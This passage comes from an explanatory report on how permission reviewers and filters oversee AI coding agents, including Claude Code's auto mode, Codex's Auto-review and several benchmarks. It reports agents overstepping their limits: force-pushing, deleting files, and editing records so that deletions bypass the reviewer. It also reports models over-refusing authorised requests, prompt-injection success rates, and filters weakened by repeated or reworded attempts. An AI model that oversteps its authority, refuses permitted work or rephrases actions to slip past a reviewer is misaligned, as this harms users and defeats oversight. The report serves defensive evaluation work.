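| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage reversed about 95% of the false blocks but also about 11% of the correct blocks on overeager actions. That is probably a good tradeoff for a tool people use all day. If one call in a thousand were overeager, only about 1% of the fast stage's blocks would be correct, compared with 17% for the two stages together.

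The 17% miss rate on overeager actions is uncertain because it comes from a small sample, with about 9 misses out of 52. The true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee denied or someone flagged later, so it leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a reviewer to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried changing the instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects. Reviewers also misjudged consent in independent tests, which the next section covers. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that they approved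 most out-of-scope actions under the original requests.

Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every command. Anthropic also advises against relying on it for high-stakes infrastructure.

### Codex reviews only at the sandbox boundary

By default, the Codex agent works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands without network access. Codex doesn't review actions within these limits. To do more, such as connect to a server or edit a file elsewhere, the agent has to request permission, and a separate Codex agent approves or denies the request.

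In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give a reason for making the reviewer a separate agent. OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete tasks, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle, whereas the reviewer's only job is to decide whether the action should run.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer's instructions cover much the same dangers as Anthropic's, including data leaks, searches for passwords and irreversible damage, but the reviewer works with different information.

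| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Included | Included |
| Agent's messages to the user | Withheld | Included |
| Tool outputs | Withheld | Included if relevant |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | Withheld | Withheld |
| Further checks | Git status before some commands | Reviewer can look things up, but rarely does |

The Codex reviewer can therefore check where the name of job abc123 came from, but it also reads text that an attacker or the agent itself could use to mislead it. Withholding this material worked better in Anthropic's comparison, but that test used a different model and different rules, so it doesn't show which design would be better for Codex.

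The two products also differ in which mistakes they can catch. Deleting a colleague's branch from a server requires network access, so in Codex's default sandbox the command would go to the reviewer. A command that deletes the user's own unsaved work in an editable folder would run without review, because the sandbox already permits it. Claude Code sends most such commands to its reviewer. However, the sandbox still limits what a dangerous command can do when no model recognises the danger.

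### OpenAI's own figures

To illustrate how often the reviewer intervenes, Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times. These ratios depend on the task and how an organisation sets up the sandbox.

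The snapshot does not show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. The team estimated the miss rate using mostly synthetic cases, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the reviewer. The model denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. The 99.3% figure covers only attacks that ran an attacker's code, exposed secrets or uploaded data. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were not serious.

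OpenAI's 90.3% is not comparable with the 83% implied by Anthropic's miss rate, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's came from real sessions. Anthropic's own reviewer did better on synthetic leaks than on real overeager actions.

OpenAI also measured unnecessary blocks. Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI employees had approved by hand in March 2026. Some of the other 0.9% may have been correct denials, since one of the reasons Trębacz and colleagues give for building Auto-review is that people approve commands they don't fully understand.

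Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and the team does not expect systems of this kind to provide deterministic guarantees. They also say that Auto-review does not protect against a scheming model, one that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox. For its own long-running agents, OpenAI combines Auto-review with sandboxing, separate agent identities and monitoring.

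### Approval fatigue

Both companies justify their reviewers partly by how people respond to permission prompts. In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of them. By August, when it announced the new default, the figure was 97%. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most prompts concern harmless commands. The same users rejected 39% of Claude's proposed plans, which suggests that they read some requests closely, although a plan can be bad for reasons unrelated to safety.

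Surveys also suggest that people pay less attention to actions than to code. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 coding agent users. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely.

Many users avoid the prompts by writing allow-rules. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of its command-line tool had written one for shell commands by June 2026. It reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow everything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as permissive. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff, including one rule that always allowed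 Codex to start an unrestricted copy of itself.

A reviewing model often replaces approval given without scrutiny, or no review. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Most often, the user had given Codex full access with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review on, and the model deleted the user's home folder by mistake after trying to redefine the variable that points to it.

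### A comparison with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to compare its reviewer with human approval. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, and the research company recorded each tester's decision.

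Of the 1,053 commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked only six commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

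The testers also had less reason to be careful than most developers, because the project was not theirs and a mistake could not destroy their work. They may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage, although knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more attentive. The result is good evidence that people can miss obvious dangers in a stream of routine prompts, but 13.6% is not a reliable estimate for a developer working on a live database.

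The comparison included only dangerous commands. A filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so interpreting the 89% requires a false-block rate, which Anthropic did not report for this study. The commands were also meant to be obviously dangerous, whereas the hard cases in March depended on whether the user had consented.

### Harm in real sessions and commissioned attacks

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026, using only those that its safety systems had flagged and that came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model rated each session's harm from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had requested the action. Deleting rows from a live database would count as a 7. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

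These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the overall risk in either mode. If auto mode sessions were flagged three times as often, they would contain serious harm slightly more often overall. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approved each step may have been doing riskier work. The field data show a difference in the same direction as the experiment, but they don't establish that auto mode caused it.

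Two outside organisations tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. In response, Anthropic gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a repository was public, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but let through about 2% of those the old version had caught.

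Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09% even with permission checks turned off, so the auto mode result reflects the models' own resistance more than the reviewer's effect. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The sandbox may account for part of that reduction. Anthropic commissioned this test of its competitor's product and notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

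### Changes since these tests

Auto mode became generally available on 10 July 2026 and became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists it as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code from version 2.1.283 onward.

The reviewer has also changed. It now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default and has a much longer list of actions to block, but some other rules have loosened. In March, the reviewer blocked pushing changes directly to a project's main branch. Version 2.1.203 allowed routine pushes to that branch, and version 2.1.211 extended the permission to most other branches, though the reviewer still checks what each push contains. The error rates from March therefore apply to an older model with different rules.

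Vaughan (2026), in *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem*, reports that OpenAI's 5 August release of Codex introduced safer default settings for Auto-review when the agent's model has strong hacking abilities. A release two days later let users hand approvals to the reviewer with a single command-line option, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI v0.147.0*.

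## Independent tests of reviewers when permission is unclear

A reviewer can approve an unauthorised action because it misapplies a rule the user has stated, or because the rule is missing from everything the reviewer reads. For example, "delete my old branches" excludes a colleague's branches, but "delete the old branches" leaves it unclear whether they are included. A better reviewer could avoid misapplying stated rules, but someone who knows what the user wants has to supply the missing ones. Outside researchers have tested the reviewers in coding products on requests that leave the user's permission unclear. In the most detailed of these tests, nearly all the out-of-scope actions broke rules that were missing from what the reviewer read.

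### AmPermBench

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. The agent has to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files ("artifacts"). The requests vary in how direct they are, how exactly they identify the target, and whether a mistake would affect a test system or a live one. For example, one request names the job to cancel, while another only mentions that some stale jobs "could use attention".

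An answer key lists the targets that the agent may change in each task. Very similar targets that belong to other people or other systems sit beside them. A language model compared each of the agent's actions with the key, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something:

| Task | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
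|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 17 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Delete artifacts | 78 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
| Delete branches | 17 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Restart services | 3 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Of these 253 actions, 93 never reached the reviewer because they were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. In these simulated tasks, files in that folder recorded which jobs, services and artifacts existed. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting an artifact, it edited the record instead. Of the 93 edits, 51 were out of scope, and all 51 took effect. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes the same exemption for file operations in a later version of Claude Code.

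Reviewing those edits would probably not have solved the problem. Among the 160 actions the reviewer judged, it allowed 64 of the 91 that were out of scope (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 that were authorised (31.9%). It blocked authorised actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones, of which it blocked 29.7%. The agent retried some blocked restarts one at a time, which inflates the number of false blocks, but the verdicts were still only weakly related to whether the answer key marked an action as authorised.

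The reviewer's decisions had more to do with how dangerous an action looked. The miss rate for all actions was lower on live systems than on test systems (74.7% vs. 88.1%), but the false-block rate was higher (34.8% vs. 9.2%). The reviewer rarely stopped a command that deleted only one of a colleague's branches, and it gave more scrutiny to commands with several targets. Ji and colleagues caution that the mix of tasks accounts for part of the difference between single-target and multi-target commands. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% with permission checks turned off.

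### Why 81% and 17% can both be right

Anthropic reported a 17% miss rate for overeager actions, but that figure and AmPermBench's 81% measure different things. Anthropic's 52 actions came from employees' real sessions, whereas AmPermBench deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Anthropic's sample includes only actions that somebody had noticed, while AmPermBench's answer key also counts actions that a user might never notice or might have accepted. Anthropic also measured the reviewer alone, while the 81% includes edits that bypass the reviewer.

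The 17% figure is the better estimate of how often the reviewer misses overreach that people recognise, and the 81% figure is better for cases where the request doesn't make clear what is allowed. Neither gives the miss rate for ordinary work, which depends on how often developers write such unclear requests and how often agents then overstep.

Agents often overstep when a request is vague. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, measured this with no reviewer in place. They wrote 2,208 versions, most of them vague, of 69 operations tasks and gave them to five combinations of coding agent and model. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. Unclear targets were the main cause of changes to the wrong thing. Hints that a mistake would affect a shared or live system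 barely made the agents less likely to act.

### Three products on the same tasks

In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the AmPermBench tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex, and Qwen Code (Alibaba's coding agent). They recorded every action that an agent submitted for review and labelled it by checking its targets against the answer key, so the results exclude edits that no reviewer saw.

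| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Each reviewer judged the actions of its own agent, so the table can't be used to rank the reviewers. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. By the end of the runs, Claude Code had made out-of-scope changes in 13 of the 128 tasks, Codex in 54 and Qwen Code in 24.

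The team then resubmitted the recorded actions, without running them, to see what would improve the verdicts. A stronger reviewer model did not help. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 returned a refusal instead of a final verdict in all 197 cases that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. On 224 authorised actions from a separate set of tasks, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

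More information did not reliably help either. The team rebuilt Qwen Code's review procedure so that any model could run it, then tested nine models in ten settings. The average miss rate was 58% with the usual information, 62% after the team added tool outputs, and 59% after it also added facts such as each target's owner. False blocks, however, fell from 25% to 16%. The effect on misses depended on the model. With all the added information, Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%.

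Both remedies failed because, for 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor the tool outputs contained the rule that put the action out of scope. For example, one request asked the agent to delete stale artifacts in a range of tickets but didn't specify whose. The reviewer might learn that an artifact belonged to someone else, but that matters only if the user wanted to limit the deletion to their own. Ji, Li and colleagues describe the answer key as a mechanical application of the limits in each request. But their broadest requests use the wording "the stale jobs" where others use "my", and the key still permits actions only on the user's own jobs.

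### Stating the scope

Yang and colleagues next added one sentence to each request to state what the agent was authorised to do. For the artifact task, the sentence allows the agent to delete only artifacts that are in the development environment, belong to a user called Alex, and are part of the authentication component. The products' own reviewers then judged the same recorded actions again.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
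|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The range for Codex covers two runs. The first column of results differs from the previous table because reviewers don't always repeat their verdicts. Claude Code's reviewer made 13, 10 and 16 misses in three passes over the same 24 actions, so small differences between these figures mean little. The improvement is much larger than that variation. Misses and false blocks both fell, which would not have happened if the sentence had only made the reviewers stricter.

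Once the scope was clear, more information did help. In the rebuilt procedure, stating the scope cut the average miss rate from 58% to 9%. Adding tool outputs lowered it to 2%, and adding the targets' attributes lowered it to 1%. Job cancellations explain most of the benefit from tool outputs. The command may contain only an identifier, as with job abc123 in the earlier example, and the job's owner appears only in an earlier output. With the scope stated, the miss rate for cancellations was 60% without tool outputs and 4% with them. Qwen Code, like Claude Code, withholds these outputs from its reviewer.

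In some of the remaining errors, the reviewer clearly misapplied its rules. Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In the second run, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In explaining 15 of those 16 approvals, it mentioned that the action was reversible or limited in scale. A simple written rule could prevent this error by blocking every action with a low authorisation rating, whatever its risk.

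Finally, the agents ran all 128 tasks again with the scope stated from the start. No agent proposed an out-of-scope action in the 384 runs across the three products, so these reruns can't measure the reviewers' miss rates. The share of tasks that ended in exactly the right state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex, and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often left tasks unfinished after blocked attempts to save notes to its memory. The extra sentence therefore helped more by guiding the agent than by guiding the reviewer.

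### Can a reviewer infer a missing rule?

These results suggest that a learned reviewer can apply a stated permission fairly well. When nobody has stated the permission, the reviewer can only infer it from a prior over what users usually want, such as that people seldom mean to delete a colleague's files. The inference will be wrong whenever a user departs from the usual pattern, and current models infer permission poorly even in typical cases. With the original requests, the model setting that best separated the two groups still missed 29% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 30% of the authorised ones.

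The experiment supports the first half of this reading less strongly than the figures suggest. Yang and colleagues derived their scope statements from the answer key, so each statement contains the rule behind the labels. The experiment shows that reviewers can apply a complete and correct rule, but it didn't test whether users would write one or how reviewers would handle a partial or mistaken one. In another study the paper cites, researchers clarified only the names of the environments, and agents still changed the wrong targets in 40% to 49% of the runs in which they changed anything.

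The miss rates for the original requests should also be interpreted with care, because some of the misses are disagreements with the answer key about what an ambiguous request means. If a user who wrote "the stale jobs" meant everyone's, approving the cancellations was correct. A cautious reviewer could resolve the ambiguity by asking the user, but the team did not measure how often that would be necessary.

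Two other studies tested how well models apply stated rules, with labels from different sources. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the operation the same, such as a refund, and varied the evidence that someone had authorised it. For example, a manager's delegation might still be active in one version but have been withdrawn in another. Three security experts labelled the cases. Two of the eight reviewers judged all 160 test cases correctly. A model trained to screen for harmful content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden requests, because a refund is not harmful in itself.

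On 1,215 further requests labeled using formal access policies, the open model Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests, so the ability to judge permission depends heavily on the model. A second reviewer, added after the larger model, blocked that model's one wrong approval but also vetoed 171 legitimate requests.

When Jing and colleagues asked the smaller model for a structured explanation along with its verdict, it gave no usable verdict in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases. Each failure blocked the action, so many blocks did not reflect a judgement about the action. As with Claude Opus 5.5's refusals, these failures look like good protection in any test that counts only the dangerous actions a filter stops.

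A reviewer's accuracy also depends on how its rules are written. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, reports tests for a commercial filter that checks each tool call against rules such as "permanently deletes data". With a one-sentence definition of each rule, the model Jev 1.14 caught 89.3% of violations but interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. After language models added examples and counterexamples to each rule, it caught 98.2% and interrupted 4.8%. The models that wrote the examples had not seen the test cases, but they had read the rulebook used to label them, so the study is partly circular, like the scope experiment. Its rules also describe kinds of action, not what a particular user has permitted.

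### SudoBench

An agent can also be given explicit permissions and judge for itself whether to act, without a separate reviewer. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. Both scenarios in a pair have the same request, document and tools. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a list of client contacts. The agent should send the list if the memo is labelled as written by a verified colleague, and refuse if it is labelled as written by an unverified outsider. Other pairs vary the list of actions permitted in the current session. A model passes a pair only if it gets both scenarios right, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

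These are the average results for ten leading models in April and May 2026, as shares of all pairs:

| Information supplied | Both halves right | Acted in both | Acted in neither | Both halves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 55.2% | 34.4% | 4.7% |
| Source labels | 20.1% | 43.0% | 34.3% | 2.5% |
| Permission lists | 45.9% | 15.1% | 37.4% | 1.6% |
| Both | 49.3% | 13.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |

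With no information, the two halves look identical, so a model can pass only by luck. This is the clearest case of a missing rule. Giving the models both kinds of information raised the share of unauthorised requests they refused from 40% to 86%.

The share of authorised requests that the models completed barely changed, at 61% to 63%. Siu and colleagues examined 500 of the failures to complete authorised requests. In 22% of them, the model refused because the data seemed sensitive, without mentioning permission. In another 12%, it claimed that a permission was missing when nothing in the scenario indicated this. A few failures came from the test's limit of five turns. In most of the rest, the model applied a rule too cautiously. The models differed widely. GPT-5.4 refused nearly everything it should have but left many authorised requests undone, while Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised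 requests and refused only 32% of unauthorised ones.

Even a filter that blocked every unauthorised call would have raised the share of pairs with both halves right only from 49.3% to 62.9%, because a filter can't make calls that the agent has declined to make.

These scores are much lower than those of the best reviewers in the refund study. One likely reason is that a SudoBench model has to both carry out the task and judge the permission, while a reviewer only has to answer one question. This supports giving the decision to a separate component, although nobody has compared the two arrangements on the same cases.

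### Unrelated and unsafe actions in OSGuard

Users leave some rules out of their requests because nearly everyone takes them for granted. A user who asks an agent to export a spreadsheet doesn't add "and don't overwrite my other files". A learned prior should be most useful for these rules, since the right guess is the same for almost every user.

OSGuard, the desktop benchmark introduced at the start, tests such cases. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan define an *unrelated* action as one that does nothing for the user's task but poses no material risk. An *unsafe* action risks a serious side effect that the task doesn't require, such as destroying data or changing the wrong file. Of the benchmark's 324 actions, 80 are allowed, 116 unrelated and 128 unsafe.

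Separating unsafe actions from unrelated ones showed that filters with similar overall accuracy make different mistakes. GPT-5.1 labelled 63.3% of actions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 60.2%. But GPT-5.1 recognised only 37% of the unrelated actions, while Claude recognised 67% of those and only 48% of the unsafe ones. The worst result came from DeAction, a filter designed to catch actions that stray from the task, running on the same Claude model. It scored 58%, compared with 84% on its designers' own benchmark, and recognised only 21% of the unsafe actions.

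Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested whether a filter makes whole tasks safer by adding a hazard to desktop tasks that an agent could already complete, without changing the user's instruction. In the export task, a file with the default name already exists, so the agent has to save under another name to avoid overwriting it. Without a filter, the agent completed 28 of the 45 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the best filter, which could reject up to three proposals at each step before ending the run, 28 tasks ended safely, 15 ended unsafely, and the filter stopped 2. The filter made one unsafe run safe and stopped two others, one unsafe and one that would have been safe.

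## What happens after a block and across many steps

When a filter blocks an action, the task is unfinished and the agent is usually still running. The system can end the task, ask a person, return a reason so the agent can try again, or carry out a fallback action. The choice affects safety because stopping can itself cause an accident, and every retry gives a harmful action another chance to pass the filter.

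### Returning a reason

Many filters for tool calls let the agent try again. After a denial, OpenAI's Codex returns the reviewer's reason and tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The agent may continue only with a clearly safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask the user. In a design from *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the agent can revise a faulty call a limited number of times. If the call is still faulty after that, the filter blocks it permanently and sends a person the full history.

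*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to tell an agent why its action was blocked. The filter checks the tool calls of simulated customer service agents against rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One version only refuses the call, while the other also names the broken rule and adds a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation. With no filter, the five Qwen models tested completed 72.7% of the tasks.

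| | Refusal only | Refusal with reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions blocked | 620 | 526 |
| Blocked actions that later met the rules and ran | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Giving the reason for a block reduced repeated attempts, but the difference in completed tasks could be due to chance. The 9% recovery rate is less bad than it sounds, because many of the blocked actions, such as changes to another customer's order, should never go ahead.

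*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) concludes from similar tasks that agents rarely recover from a block. The success rate after an intervention was about 21% in the easier settings and near zero in the hardest. But the two small models tested seldom succeeded even without a block. Episodes in which the only problem was a rejected action succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for episodes with no rejections or errors. Agents also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens with checking, although part of that increase came from a separate planning step.

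Recovery may be harder when the block was a mistake. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tracked what agents did after a filter called AttriGuard blocked an action. In 12 of 13 cases where the blocked action was unauthorised, the agent went on to complete an authorised one. In the nine cases where the filter wrongly blocked an authorised action, the agent never achieved the authorised result. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because after a false block the filter is refusing the correct action.

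An agent that retries can also reach the user's goal by a less safe route. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to scan a report before uploading it. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent might find another scanner, or it might upload the report unscanned. A rule that depends on earlier events can prevent the unscanned upload by allowing an upload only after a scan of the same file. LeanGuard's rules can express such conditions.

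A filter can sometimes correct a blocked call. Sankar and colleagues searched for permitted versions of 252 recorded calls that LeanGuard had blocked because of a wrong argument. They found one for 88 of them, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. The designer has to specify which edits preserve the user's intent. The team did not test how agents would respond to the corrections.

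### Asking a person

Asking a person works only if someone answers in time. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. But so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion.

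Fortune (2025) reported that some of the cars stopped in the middle of junctions, where other drivers had to swerve around them. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. Waiting for an answer may be reasonable for one car but can cause gridlock when the same event makes many cars wait at once. A company that staffs for the average number of requests will have too few people on such a day.

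### When stopping is dangerous

Pandya and colleagues designed their filter, ReGuard, for situations where the agent cannot simply stop. In their driving simulation, a car moves at constant speed among obstacles, and a language model can only steer it. ReGuard is another, small language model that reads a text description of the scene. It learns from simulated driving to estimate

safety value of an action = the smallest distance to any obstacle or road edge that the car will ever reach, if it takes this action and then steers as safely as possible

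If the value is positive, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise, ReGuard's fallback policy steers the car. If the car can go straight for one more step and still pass an obstacle with 2 metres to spare, the value of going straight is 2. One step later, going straight might leave too little room for even the sharpest turn. The value would then be negative, so ReGuard would turn the car while there is still time. ReGuard learns where the safe region ends, whereas a shield computes it from a model.

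When ReGuard steered for the whole trip, the car reached its goal 77.3% of the time and failed 18.8% of the time. A version with access to the car's exact position reached the goal 85.2% of the time. GPT-5, now several generations old, reached it 39.5% of the time with minimal reasoning.

The team also used ReGuard as a filter for three Llama models, which completed more trips with it than with any alternative. One alternative stopped the car whenever it predicted that the next step would cause a crash. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended when it stopped the car, and a real car at speed could not stop instantly. The models completed no more trips with this filter than they did alone. Giving it a good steering policy to fall back on barely helped, because it looked only one step ahead and often predicted a crash too late.

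ReGuard overestimated its fallback policy's ability to rescue the car later. It correctly approved 99% of the actions from which the policy could recover, but caught only 56% of those from which the policy could not. It also needs a simulator for training, and its safety requirement must stay fixed.

In a second test, each online shopping cart started over a $50 budget, and the agent could remove at most five items before checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o each brought seven of eight carts within the budget, while three Llama models each did so for four or five.

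### Deadlock

One of those carts held seven items costing $469.89 in total, and the most expensive cost $209.99. No single removal could bring the total under $50. A filter that allowed only actions that leave the cart within the budget would block every removal, and the cart would stay over budget. A coding agent could get stuck in the same way if every edit had to leave all tests passing and the repair needed changes to two files.

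Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, studied this problem on a simulated power grid. The grid starts with overloaded lines, and a language model has to fix them by adjusting equipment. The filter first tries each proposed action on a copy of the simulator. It then approves a valid action if

overloaded lines after ⊆ overloaded lines before, and

σᵢ(after) ≤ max(1.05 · σᵢ(before), σᵢ(before) + 0.001) for every line *i* overloaded before

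where σᵢ is the severity of line *i*'s overload. In words, the action must not overload a new line or make an existing overload more than slightly worse. The grid doesn't have to be fully safe yet.

A simpler rule that approves any action that lowers the total overload could let one line get much worse. If two lines have overloads of 10 each and an action changes them to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1, but the overload on one line nearly doubles. Zhou and colleagues proved that no single score can avoid such mistakes, because a score has to rank every pair of situations, even when each is worse than the other in some way.

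The agent had eight steps to repair the grid and could make up to three proposals at each step. The table shows how many runs ended with no overloads, first for three selected faults and then for all 24.

| Filter's rule | Three faults | All 24 faults |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1 of 21 | – |
| Grid must be fully safe after the action | 0 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| Total overload may rise by at most 5% | 9 of 21 | 96 of 120 |
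| No newly overloaded lines | 20 of 21 | 113 of 120 |
| SiLR's full rule | 21 of 21 | 120 of 120 |

The zeros follow from the choice of faults, since the team selected only faults that take several actions to fix and that a planning algorithm could repair. The first row is more surprising because the agent did far better with a good filter than with none. After a rejection, the agent proposes another action from the same situation, so the filter guides its search for a repair. A rule based on the total can accept an early action that lowers the total but leaves the agent stuck. Loosening this rule did not solve the problem. The agent recovered in 5, 9, 7 and 7 of the 21 runs when the rule permitted increases of 0%, 5%, 10% and 20%, respectively.

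The limit on each line adds little to recovery but a lot to safety. Of 42,410 unsafe actions on grids with both overloaded lines and voltage faults, the rule against new overloads allowed 63.2%, rules based on a single score allowed 41% to 54%, and the full rule allowed none.

SiLR's rule could block repairs that require making something temporarily worse, such as taking a service offline. In the grid, however, the team found a permitted order of repairs for all 689 double faults they checked. The filter also needs an accurate simulator. Because the rule lets each overload grow by 5% per step, an overload could grow by 48% over eight approved steps.

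### How retries weaken a filter

The retries that help an agent find a safe repair can also help a harmful action get through. If each harmful proposal has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

This is 27% for three attempts and 65% for ten. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to agents that run unattended for many rounds. If a filter stops 95% of attacks and its failures are independent, it is more likely than not to fail within 14 rounds.

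Wu and colleagues warn that the independence of repeated attempts is only an assumption. If a fixed rule always misses one in ten kinds of harmful call and always catches the others, ten identical attempts have a 10% chance of success, the same as one. In their tests of an ordinary filter, attacks succeeded in 2.9% of five-round episodes and 6.2% of both ten-round and 20-round episodes. Independent attempts at the five-round rate would have succeeded in about 11% of 20-round episodes.

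Repeated attempts on a language model can be closer to independent. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured how often one small model followed planted instructions. From this, it estimates a 99.6% chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed, or 93.6% if the attacker only resent the same text.

Later attempts can also be more likely to pass than the first. An agent that reads why the filter refused an action can fix the problem, but it can also learn to describe the same action in terms the filter is more likely to accept. If each refusal raised the chance of passing by five percentage points, from 10% on the first attempt to 55% on the tenth, at least one of the ten would pass 98% of the time.

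Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn. An approval resets the first count but not the second. At the 0.4% false-block rate that Anthropic measured for its own reviewer, the chance of three independent false blocks in a row would be about one in 16 million. Three denials in a row therefore suggest that the agent is persisting with something it shouldn't do or that the filter keeps misjudging the same request, and a person can sort out either problem.

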